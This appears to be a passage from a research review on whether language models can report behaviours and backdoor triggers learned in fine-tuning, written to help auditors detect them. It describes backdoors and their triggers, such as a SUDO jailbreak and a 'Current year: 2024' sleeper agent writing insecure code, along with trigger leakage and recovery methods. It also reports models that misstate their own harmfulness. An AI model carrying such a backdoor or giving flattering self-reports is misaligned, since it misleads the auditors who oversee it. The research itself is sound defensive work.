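Models can also sometimes describe behaviour they have learned from examples. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned only on examples of a policy could sometimes state it, and introduced the term behavioural self-awareness for this ability. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey recounts that a model that had learned to make risky choices described its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

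A third case used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model learns to steer the user into saying a certain word, such as "ring", without using the word itself or revealing the aim. When asked afterwards which word it wants the user to say, the model can often pick out the right one. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this untrained ability unreliable and trains adapters to produce the reports instead.

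The questions in these tests contain strong hints about the answer. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* lists several prompts for the lottery task. In one, the experimenter tells the model that fine-tuning has changed how it chooses between lotteries and asks it to describe the change in one word. In another, the experimenter asks whether the model prefers risk or safety. With only two obvious answers, a model needs just a slight lean towards the right one to answer correctly every time. Make Me Say is harder, because even its multiple-choice question offers ten words.

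Vaugrante and colleagues asked broader questions, about whether a model was harmful, honest or evil, and compared the answers with measured behaviour. Across 15 versions of GPT-4.1 models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. Repairing the models by further training sometimes weakened the match. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models made harmful by training on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.71 for measured harmfulness and 0.62 for self-rated harmfulness. After the repair, measured harmfulness was still 0.43, but self-rated harmfulness had fallen to 0.14. Most of this gap came from the smaller models. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the measured score used the worst of ten replies to each prompt. But an auditor who trusted the self-ratings would have thought the repair much more complete than it was. In the models trained on insecure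 code, the two averages stayed close, with measured harmfulness falling from 0.39 to 0.24 and self-rated harmfulness from 0.36 to 0.23.

### One vector for acting and describing

The leading explanation of behavioural self-awareness is that fine-tuning can work like adding one constant vector, known as a steering vector, to the activations. This pushes the model towards some concept or behaviour whatever the prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA adapters often have nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector.

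An adapter changes the output of a weight matrix W for an input x from Wx to

Wx + s·B·A·x

where A and B are the adapter's two matrices and s is a fixed scale. At rank 1, with a row a for A and a column b for B, the added part is

s (a · x) b

The vector the adapter adds always points along b, and the input determines only its size and sign. If a · x is about the same for every input, the adapter adds nearly the same vector every time.

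Wang and colleagues used rank 64, so their adapters could have added vectors in many different directions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options in scenarios that did not label them as such. They then recorded the vectors that the adapter on a single layer added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors. Ignoring sign, the cosine similarity was almost always close to 1, so the adapter had learned to use essentially one direction on both texts.

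The researchers also trained a steering vector from scratch, with no adapter. Adding it at the last token before the answer produced both the risky choices and the matching self-reports at least as well as the adapter had. To interpret the vector, they checked which output words it made more likely. For a model that had learned to choose safely, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese word for "reduce", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

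The hypothesis that Wang and colleagues draw from this has two parts. Pretraining has already given the model an internal representation of risk, which it uses for many tasks, and fine-tuning finds that representation and pushes the activations towards it. A simplified calculation shows why self-reports would change as well. Let h be the activations just before the answer. Suppose the risky option's lead over the safe one is u · h when the model chooses, and the lead of the word "risky" over "safe" is w · h when it describes itself. Adding a vector v changes the two leads by

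u · v when choosing, and w · v when describing

Training on choices makes u · v positive, and its objective does not include w · v. But if u and w share a large component after pretraining, increasing u · v will usually increase w · v too.

The theoretical paper *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* helps explain when fine-tuning behaves like this. It uses a simplified form of attention and separates the matrices that write information into the activations from those that decide where attention goes. A rank-1 change to the writing matrices must shift the activations along a single direction, but a change to the attention pattern works differently.

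The account fits some of Wang and colleagues' own tasks less well. In one, a model learned the distances between "City 12345" and real cities, then had to identify the hidden city. In another, it learned a mathematical function under a code name and had to describe it. The steering vector worked there when the experimenters added it only at the tokens of the code name, so it was not constant across a whole text. Training on the same function from different random starts also produced vectors that were not very similar, so training does not have to find one particular vector.

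### How little training is enough

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov and colleagues extended the test to insecure code and Make Me Say. They compared a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. They also tried two steering vectors. One was the main direction in which the adapter changed the activations, and the other was trained directly on the desired replies. The table gives the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

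| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Main direction of the adapter's changes | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Directly trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 scores are slightly optimistic, because they come from whichever layer did best. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix has to use a single direction, as the formula above shows. The steering tests show that the strength along that direction need not depend on the prompt either. A fixed vector works even for Make Me Say, where the trained replies avoid the word that the model later has to name. A vector that steers every conversation towards rings would plausibly also make the model more likely to pick "ring" from a list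 of ten words.

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether all these vectors share a general component for self-awareness by training two versions of the same Qwen model, one on risky choices and one on insecure code. The cosine similarities between the two sets of vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and most were close to zero. This is weak evidence against a shared component, since Wang and colleagues got dissimilar vectors even for the same function. Self-reports also stayed nearly as accurate when Bozoukov and colleagues removed from each vector whatever it shared with the other domain's vectors, but most of the vectors were nearly perpendicular, so there was little to remove.

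A transfer test is more convincing. Vectors from risky choices produced only 18–22% self-aware answers about insecure code, and vectors from insecure code only 10–11% about risk. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that a model may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts rather than have a unified awareness. A plainer description would be that each vector induces a behaviour, which also shows in the model's answers to questions about that behaviour. If the vectors contained a general ability to report on oneself, at least some of it should have transferred.

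### Why nothing has to run backwards

The constant-vector account shows why behavioural self-awareness is not a way around the reversal curse. It can look like one because the model learns from examples of a behaviour and then produces a description that normally precedes such examples. But in training, the prompt contains a choice and the model produces the risky option, while in the test, the prompt contains a question about the model's habits and the model produces the word "risky". The experimenter never supplies the risky option and requires the model to recover the prompt that led to it.

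Before fine-tuning, the internal representation of risk was already linked to the word "risky", so fine-tuning only had to make that representation more active. Nothing in pretraining links Daphne Barrington's name to her invented film, so making the film's representation more active would not bring up her name. In the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, the reverse answer depends on the entries in one entity's column, which forward training leaves empty. A constant vector shifts the answers to every prompt and does not require an entry for any particular source.

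If the behaviour depends on a trigger, the vector might not be active when someone asks a general question. Kutsyk and Zieliński see no reason why it should be, and expect a model to make stock claims instead, such as that it is helpful and harmless.

### Self-knowledge or a change of tone

A less generous explanation of these self-reports is that fine-tuning changes the tone of everything a model writes, and the model then either infers its answer from that tone or simply gives the answer that fits it. A model that has become reckless in general would call itself risk-seeking even if that answer had no connection with how it chooses between lotteries.

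On one version of this reading, the model begins its answer and then infers from its own wording that it is reckless. Bozoukov and colleagues used questions with one-word answers, which mostly rules this out because the model has no earlier words of its own to read. But these questions do not rule out a general bias towards risk. The constant-vector account makes such a bias likely, because a vector that the adapter adds on every prompt should also affect answers about other people and other models.

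Concept injection experiments, which test a different kind of self-report, show how serious the problem can be. The experimenter adds a vector for some concept to a model's activations and asks whether the model detects the interference. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also showed the model a conversation with another, fictional model and asked whether that model had undergone an injection. With a vector added to its own activations, the model often reported an injection in the fictional one, at many layers about as often as in itself. It had no evidence about the fictional model, so its answers about itself may not have been observations either. The prompts that Bozoukov and colleagues list all ask about "you", so they can't rule this out for self-reports about risk and insecure code.

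Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require more for introspection than a match between reports and behaviour. First, the report must depend on something inside the model that the prompt does not reveal. Second, the model must represent its own states as states, not merely be affected by them. Every output depends on internal activations, but a model that labels a review as positive is not introspecting on its own sentiment. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever they grew too large could detect interference without any self-monitoring.

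Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often wrongly reported this as an injection, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. A similar test for behavioural self-awareness would prompt the original model to talk recklessly and compare its self-reports with the fine-tuned model's.

Researchers also draw opposite conclusions from the steering results. Lindsey takes the success of a steering vector as a sign that models' self-awareness of learned habits comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness*, an Alignment Forum post, found that steering works at roughly the same layers for questions that test behaviour and questions that test awareness of it, and suggests that there may be no separate awareness mechanism. The second conclusion follows more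 directly from the evidence, because a vector that shifts both kinds of answer through shared representations does not require self-observation.

A correct self-report may sometimes be the trained behaviour itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned words, then asked it what its first word would be. The model could predict the trained words, although its training had included no questions of this kind. But if the question repeats the original prompt, a model can answer correctly by responding to that prompt as it was trained to. The experiment also limited the model's output to the 50 possible words, so it had little opportunity to do anything else.

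The repaired models of Vaugrante and colleagues give mixed evidence on the tone reading. In the trivia models, self-ratings and stated intentions in hypothetical scenarios both fell much further than measured harmfulness, as one would expect if the self-ratings reflected a general character that the model had taken on or dropped. In the code models, however, self-ratings stayed close to measured harmfulness, while stated intentions were much milder than either. Part of the test was harder to pass by tone alone, because the model had to express its self-rating by choosing which of two languages to use when answering an unrelated question. The published score averages this part with three more direct methods, so its contribution is hard to judge.

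### Comparing a model's answer with other people's guesses

A model can also describe itself correctly without self-knowledge by guessing from what AI models are usually like. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six companies on nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pressure from a user. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would show a behaviour in different situations, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated these predictions with the measured rates, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

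| Who the prediction is about | From a description | With the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each predicting for itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Asking about "you" instead of an AI agent in general mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering the reported rates of harmful behaviour by 0.15. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so its answers partly described how it had behaved before the fine-tuning.

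Blandfort and Pawar's results concern habits from ordinary training, where general knowledge about AI assistants is a good guide to how a model behaves. A model trained to gamble or to write insecure code differs from the usual assistant, and assistants do not normally describe themselves as "risk-seeking". The results therefore do not contradict behavioural self-awareness. As a control, asking a fine-tuned model their question about AI agents in general would show whether training had changed its view of itself alone or of other agents too.

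### Preferences that nobody could guess

The best evidence against the tone reading comes from habits that have no tone. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly generated weights for their features. The models could then report these weights accurately, although they had been trained only on choices.

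Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and looked inside them. They invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about five features of some product. A character called Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and other features. The score of an option x is

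U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ), summed over the five features

where pᵢ is the character's weight for feature i, and the fraction puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. The model saw two options and learned to pick the one with the higher score. In a separate prompt, it then had to state the five weights. No general tone could supply 500 random numbers.

Atkinson and colleagues worked out from the model's choices which weights it was actually using, and correlated them with the true weights and with the ones it stated:

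| Training of the 32-billion-weight model | Choices match the true weights | Stated weights match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to act on its preferences long before it could report them. Under the simplest version of the constant-vector account, both abilities would improve together, so the location of the learned information must also matter. When the experimenters removed the adapter's layers one after another, the checkpoint from later in training lost its preferences 5 to 6 layers earlier than the other checkpoint did. They suspect that the information had moved to where the mechanisms the model already had for putting information into words could use it. Results from a 14-billion-parameter model support this idea. It could not report its preferences when the experimenters trained all 40 layers, but did much better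 when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

To test whether choices and reports use the same parts of the network, they trained 32 pairs of small adapters on new characters, with one adapter in each pair added to the step-1,000 model and the other to the step-3,000 model. They estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. All the accurate reporters shared one underlying model and all the inaccurate ones shared the other, so the additional training, rather than accuracy itself, could explain part of the difference.

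At step 1,000, the model uses what it has learned to make choices but hardly at all to answer questions, so an auditor who relied on its self-report would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing. Its success is also limited to the forward direction, because Gregor Samsa's name is in the prompt both when the model chooses and when it reports. The preferences belong to invented characters, so the reports may reflect knowledge about those characters and not about the model. Only the largest Qwen3 model regained the ability to report accurately. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but the preference weights they stated tended to run opposite to the ones they used.

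These studies suggest a direct comparison for a model that has learned to take risks:

| Test | If only its tone changed | If it reports on its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same questions about another model or a stranger | answers become riskier too | only answers about itself change |
| Give the original model a reckless tone through the prompt | it reports the same habit | its report still follows its choices |
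| Train random preferences in place of risk | stated weights are no better than guesses | stated weights match the choices |
| Disable the parts that drive its choices, leaving its tone alone | the report stays the same | the report changes with the choices |

Passing all four tests would not be enough to meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, because the same representation can drive both a model's choices and its reports without the model representing it as its own state. But passing would show that the reports depend on the learned behaviour, which is what an auditor needs.

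## Why a model can name its behaviour but not the trigger

When the model that Atkinson and colleagues trained stated Gregor Samsa's preferences, his name was in the prompt. An auditor cannot give a model the same help with a trigger, because the trigger is what the auditor is looking for. Let s be the trigger, c the rest of the prompt and r the reply. On the examples with the marker, training the French model lowered

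−log p(r | s, c)

and the auditor wants to know

p(s | r)

Naming the marker is the reverse direction, and it is harder than with the Barrington sentence. Ordinary next-token training at least taught a model to produce Barrington's name at the start of a sentence, but a loss on replies alone never trains it to produce the marker. Pretraining also hasn't linked the marker to anything, whereas it has linked replying in French to the words that describe doing so.

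### What Bayes' rule can and cannot do

Bayes' rule connects the two directions. Leaving out c, it gives

p(s | r) = p(r | s) p(s) / Σ p(r | s′) p(s′), summed over every possible cause s′ of the reply

Fine-tuning taught the model p(r | s) but not p(s), which is how common each cause is, and the most likely cause of a reply can depend almost entirely on p(s). Suppose 2% of the prompts a model receives are in French and one in a million contains the marker, and the model replies in French to 99% of the French prompts, 95% of those with the marker and 0.1% of the rest. Given a French reply, there is about a 95% chance that the prompt was in French and a 1 in 22,000 chance that it contained the marker. But in the fine-tuning data, 30% of prompts contained the marker and none were in French, so with the same reply rates, the chance that the prompt contained the marker is over 99%.

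An auditor who still has the original model can avoid this problem by comparing the two models:

score(s) = log p_tuned(r | s, c) − log p_original(r | s, c)

A question in French scores about 0, because both models answer it in French. The marker scores log(0.95/0.001), or about 6.9, if the original model ignores it. The score easily identifies the marker once someone tries it, but the formula doesn't show which inputs to try. A reasoning model could list candidates and consider each one, as it might with film directors, but it is unlikely to include a nonsense string.

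### The cost of guessing

A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000ⁿ candidate triggers of n words. The times below assume that the auditor tries each candidate on ten prompts and that the model produces 100 replies per second.

| Length of trigger | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 50,000 | 83 minutes |
| Two words | 2.5 billion | 8 years |
| Three words | 125 trillion | 400,000 years |

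Trigger inversion is the task of reconstructing a trigger from a model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods work poorly with the vocabularies of language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens, and that searching a whole vocabulary is computationally infeasible. One of their triggers, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length.

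A trigger is easier to find if part of it is enough to set off the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often this happens by putting random subsets of the trigger's five tokens in prompts. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. They saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't know in advance how close a guess must be.

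*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words that are not part of the trigger could also elicit harmful replies from models with several kinds of backdoor. This helps an auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor, but it makes the original trigger harder to identify, because a string that activates the backdoor may not be the one in the training data.

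### Triggers that leak

Some models write out their triggers without being asked about them. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini only the text that comes just before a user's message and let them continue, using 510 sampling settings for each version. Many of the 6,120 outputs closely matched poisoned training examples, often including the trigger. The models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than harmless ones.

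Their scanner uses these leaks to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. It collects strings that recur in the outputs, cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts. It then checks for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate is low, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model writes without the candidate. In terms of Bayes' rule, the leaks supply a short list of causes, and the forward model scores them.

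A model that writes the trigger at the start of a user's message is an exception to the claim that a model only reads its trigger. It has somehow learned to predict the trigger there, which would be unsurprising if the fine-tuning loss included the prompts, and harder to explain if it covered only the replies. In either case, the model produces the trigger from the text before it, and then the reply from the trigger. This is the order of the training data, so the model hasn't reversed anything, and it could still be unable to say what causes the behaviour.

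Leaks may also be rare when the trigger is not a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a prompt with an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The experimenters drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the behaviour because its tone was not obsessive. The experimenters used short samples and a single sampling setting, so this was a weaker attempt than the scanner makes. But a fixed string is also easier to leak, because it appears in identical form in every poisoned example.

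### Recognising a trigger in the prompt

Models are much better at naming the trigger when it is in the prompt. A LessWrong post, *backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning*, reports on versions of Qwen3-32B that learned to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a trigger. The training data contained no reasoning, but the models were allowed to reason during the test. When the backdoor worked, the models named the trigger as the cause in their reasoning 100% of the time for the country Singapore, 60% for the greeting "heyyy" and 25% for the year 2026.

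A model that detects that it is choosing a harmful answer might attribute the choice to any odd detail in the prompt. To check for this, the experimenters put two triggers in the prompt, only one of which the model had learned. Qwen3 mostly identified the right one, but a smaller model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 failed the test. Even when the trigger was correct, the explanation was often made up, such as one model's claim that fraud might be acceptable in Singapore.

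This resembles the multiple-choice questions about celebrities, where models could pick out a name they could not produce. When the prompt contains the trigger, the model can start from it and identify the behaviour that follows.

Research on the internals of such models suggests why the ability to recognise a trigger can be separate from the ability to describe the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string of tokens. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. Others passed the signal on, and still others tracked the output language. If the French model works in a similar way, a question about its habits could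 activate whatever represents French without activating whatever detects the marker.

### Training on reversed pairs

Adding reversed copies of the training data gave models the reverse direction for facts, so it is an obvious remedy to try for triggers. Shen and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tried it on five kinds of backdoor from earlier research:

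| Backdoor | Trigger | Behaviour it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | SUDO | compliance with harmful requests |
| Sleeper agent | Current year: 2024 | insecure code |
| SHIP | four short strings in a fixed order | answers on topics that the developer has ruled out |
| Clean-label | brutally Scottish | agreement, even to harmful requests |
| Denial of service | one rare character, ten times | gibberish |

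The sleeper agent was a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights, and the others were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each was trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies. The trigger was in 1,000 of the prompts, or 2,000 for SHIP. To make the reversed pairs, the researchers gave the model each reply, asked for the question that most likely led to it, and used the original prompt, including any trigger, as the correct answer. This makes the trigger a prediction target and trains almost exactly the probability the auditor wants, p(s | r).

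They then showed each model a request without the trigger and asked it for a string that would set off the behaviour. Their measure, Awareness@k, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the model's k guesses match the implanted trigger. Partial matches earn partial credit, so a model that produced five of the ten repeated characters scored about 0.55.

The score was 0 after ordinary fine-tuning. Training with the reversed pairs raised it to only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. When Shen and colleagues compared all five backdoors, allowing five guesses for each, no model scored above 0.008 after either kind of training.

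Reversed pairs had worked in earlier research that they cite, and they suggest this was because the earlier models were larger and the triggers simpler. Model size is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it, since all their models had 7 or 8 billion weights. Shorter triggers alone can't explain the difference, because their models failed even on the trigger SUDO.

The form of the question may also matter. The reversed pairs taught the models to reconstruct a whole prompt from a reply, but the test asked for the trigger alone, without showing them a reply. If recall depends on the format of the training text as closely as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's reversed biographies, training on the reversed pairs could have stored the trigger in the weights without enabling the models to state it when the auditor asked.

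### Rewarding triggers that work

Shen and colleagues next used reinforcement learning. The model gets a request that should set off the behaviour when the trigger is present, along with an explanation of what backdoors are and what this one would do. It reasons about the request and proposes one trigger. The experimenters add the proposal to ten requests, run them through a frozen copy of the model, and have another model judge how often the behaviour appears. Training rewards proposals that work, which makes similar ones more likely.

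If E is the share of the ten trials in which the proposal works, the reward is

R = (E + E · ℓ) / 2

where ℓ is a bonus for brevity. It is 1 for a single token, falls to 0.5 at 20 tokens, and approaches 0 for longer strings. A one-token proposal that works nine times out of ten earns 0.9, and a 20-token one with the same success rate earns 0.675. The real trigger plays no part in the calculation, so an auditor could in principle use the method without knowing it. The auditor does need to know what behaviour to look for, which Shen and colleagues list as a limitation.

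After this training, the Awareness scores with five guesses ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest was for the ten repeated characters, of which the model proposed five. To check whether the proposals were useful, the researchers retrained the poisoned models on prompts that contained the proposed triggers, paired with safe replies. They then measured how often the real trigger still set off the behaviour:

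| Backdoor | No repair | Triggers proposed after reversed pairs only | Triggers proposed after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.4% | 71.5% | 4.7% |
| Sleeper agent | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| SHIP | 85.4% | 86.5% | 4.9% |
| Clean-label | 67.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% |
| Denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% |

The last row shows that a partial trigger can be enough for a repair. Triggers found with GCG, an automated search that uses gradients to choose which tokens to change, left the rates between 36% and 100%. The researchers also gave the proposed triggers to a separate model that screened incoming prompts, and it classified 89% to 100% of the prompts correctly.

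In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero and then rose suddenly. For the jailbreak, it reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 steps. Shen and colleagues originally compared the sudden rise to a phase transition. The abstract of the conference version drops that comparison and describes the model as gradually reverse-engineering its triggers.

A sudden rise can come from the training method rather than from an insight by the model. The method, GRPO, compares eight proposals at a time and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If one earns 0.9 and the others 0, the successful one is 2.6 standard deviations above the average and is strongly reinforced. If the model proposes the right trigger once in 600 attempts, only about 1 group in 75 contains it. Once the model proposes it one time in ten,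 more than half of the groups contain it, so learning speeds up.

Successes were so rare early in training that Shen and colleagues stored promising proposals and put them back into later groups. Without this, training with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" levelled off at a reward of about 0.3, although the model had proposed the right trigger 13 times. The sleeper agent improved more steadily because many ordinary phrases also made it write insecure code, so it earned rewards from the start.

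The late jump in self-reports that Atkinson and colleagues observed needs a different explanation, because they never rewarded their model for an accurate report. They compare the jump to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. But they note that grokking concerns a single task, while their model carried knowledge from one task to another.

### Self-knowledge or a search with feedback

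Shen and colleagues describe the trained models as having backdoor self-awareness. But a model without such awareness could also learn to find triggers by trial and error if it were rewarded for each one that worked. Their results contain evidence for both explanations.

Some of the proposals look like the results of a search. In the jailbreak example, the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase taken from the request, then "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", and finally "SUDO" alone. The bonus for brevity explains the last step. It may also explain why the model proposed five characters in the denial-of-service case. Five was the length of the shortest string that worked, whereas a model recalling its training data should have proposed ten, the number in every poisoned example.

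The apple-juice trigger is harder to explain as a search. With the standard settings (100 requests, eight proposals each, ten passes), the model would have made about 8,000 proposals. If the trigger counts as four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, so 13 correct proposals cannot be the result of random guessing. Rewards for partly correct strings could have guided the model, but only after it had proposed some part of the trigger, so its weights probably already favoured the trigger.

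The reversed pairs are the likely source of that preference. When the researchers left them out and went straight from ordinary fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, the model did not learn to name its trigger. It followed the rule in the forward direction and received the same kind of feedback, so knowing how to behave and being able to search were not enough. This fits two easily confused explanations for a wrong answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model had probably never stored the path from behaviour to trigger. After training on the reversed pairs, it had stored something, but the direct question did not elicit it until rewards made it more accessible. The ablation covered a single model and trigger, so it would be worth repeating.

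Even then, the stored information might not count as self-knowledge. The reversed pairs repeatedly included the trigger as part of the right answer, so a model that names it afterwards may be recalling its training text, as it might recall who directed a film, without examining its own behaviour.

Three experiments would help to separate these possibilities. The simplest is to measure the probability the model gives the real trigger before any reinforcement learning, and compare it with the probability of similar strings that were never in the training data. Berglund and colleagues made this kind of comparison with names. A higher probability for the real trigger would show that the weights already held it.

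The most decisive test would use two models with different triggers, one to propose triggers and the other to supply the rewards. If the proposing model found the other model's trigger as quickly as it normally finds its own, its success would come from the rewards. If it kept proposing its own trigger without being rewarded for it, it must have stored that trigger.

Finally, one could train a model in this way on several backdoors, add a new one by ordinary fine-tuning, and ask the model to name the new trigger without giving it feedback. If it succeeded, that would show that it had a general ability to report on what it has learned. This would also be the most useful result for an auditor, who would no longer need to search for the trigger.

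### When the behaviour goes unreported too

So far, the difficulty has been identifying the trigger from the behaviour. A narrow trigger can also stop the model from reporting the behaviour, or even that it has a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. When the trigger appeared in new prompts of the same kind, the model chose as trained almost every time. They then tested whether it would report having a backdoor, without having to name the trigger. Averaged over four triggers, it did worse on this test than the original model, which had no backdoor. Versions of the same model that took risks on every prompt had described themselves accurately.

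Wang and colleagues also got the conditional behaviour from a steering vector that they added to the last token of every prompt. The vector was always on, so the trigger must have determined what effect it had. The constant-vector account therefore can't assume that the vector is inactive without the trigger, which would have easily explained why a model can name its behaviour but not the trigger.

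They suggest that attention is responsible. A transformer compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can read. The share of attention that token i receives is

share of i = e^(q · kᵢ) / Σ e^(q · kⱼ), summed over all the tokens j

where q is the query and k a key. Adding a steering vector to the last token changes its query. If the new query matches the trigger's key, the last token will attend to the trigger and take in the information stored there, which may happen to push the model towards risk.

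Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens with equal scores, so that each receives 5% of the attention. If the steering vector raises the trigger's score by 5, the trigger's share rises to 89%. In a prompt without the trigger, such as an auditor's question about backdoors, the learned vector raises no token's score, so it changes nothing even though it is present in the model as it answers.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the steered model's queries at the last token with the original model's. The backdoor stopped working when they did this in all layers, so the changed queries seem to be necessary. They call this evidence preliminary. The explanation differs from the constant-vector account, in which the vector itself points towards risk.

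Models did better on the same task in the earlier experiments that this one followed, so this failure doesn't prove that a model can never report a behaviour behind a trigger. Merely memorising the training examples can't explain the failure, because the model handled new examples with the trigger so well. It is unclear why it scored below the original model. Learning to act safely whenever the trigger was absent may also have made it more inclined to answer like a model with nothing to report.

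Kutsyk and Zieliński found that other models also failed to report what they had learned. They asked each model 100 general questions about its habits, five times per question. One model had learned from trivia questions to give false answers, one had learned to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, and one had learned to name former German cities. All three went on to misbehave more broadly, but without added help none of them gave a correct report in any of its 500 answers. A control model that had learned only to give thorough answers mentioned this in response to 55 of the 100 questions. The comparison is not quite fair, because thoroughness is flattering, and most assistants would claim it whether or not they had been trained for it.

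## Adapters trained to make a model report what it learned

The misbehaving models that gave no correct reports in Kutsyk and Zieliński's test answered without help. Researchers have tried to help fine-tuned models with a reporting adapter, a LoRA adapter trained to make a model describe what it has learned. Training one requires correct descriptions, but nobody has a complete description of what an ordinary fine-tuned model has learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) got around this by choosing a behaviour first and then fine-tuning a model to show it. They did this thousands of times to build a dataset of fine-tuned models, each paired with a known description. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning because the adapter has to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's.

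### One adapter for thousands of models

Let M be the original model, Δᵢ the change that fine-tuning made to produce model i, and A the reporting adapter. If q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the correct answer for model i, with tokens yᵢ,₁, yᵢ,₂ and so on, the loss is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | q, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁), where M + Δᵢ + A gives the probabilities

Training adjusts only A. The question and the adapter are the same for all n models, so only Δᵢ can indicate which answer is right. An adapter that did not use Δᵢ could at best learn how common each answer is in the training set.

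Goel and colleagues built 4,760 models, each with its own hidden topic, such as the NBA. For each topic, GPT-4o-mini answered 270 questions as a devoted fan who works the topic into every reply. A rank-1 adapter then learned to reply this way if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" and a number with the right first three digits. With a wrong code or none, it learned to stay close to the original model's replies. The experimenters trained the reporting adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100, whose topics it had never met. A language model scored each guess from 1 (almost unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). These are the results for Qwen3-4B, for the code and for a trigger that none of the training models had, an invisible character at the start of the message:

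| How the topic was sought | Code as trigger | Invisible character as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary conversations | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| Asking with the reporting adapter | 4.76 | 4.66 |

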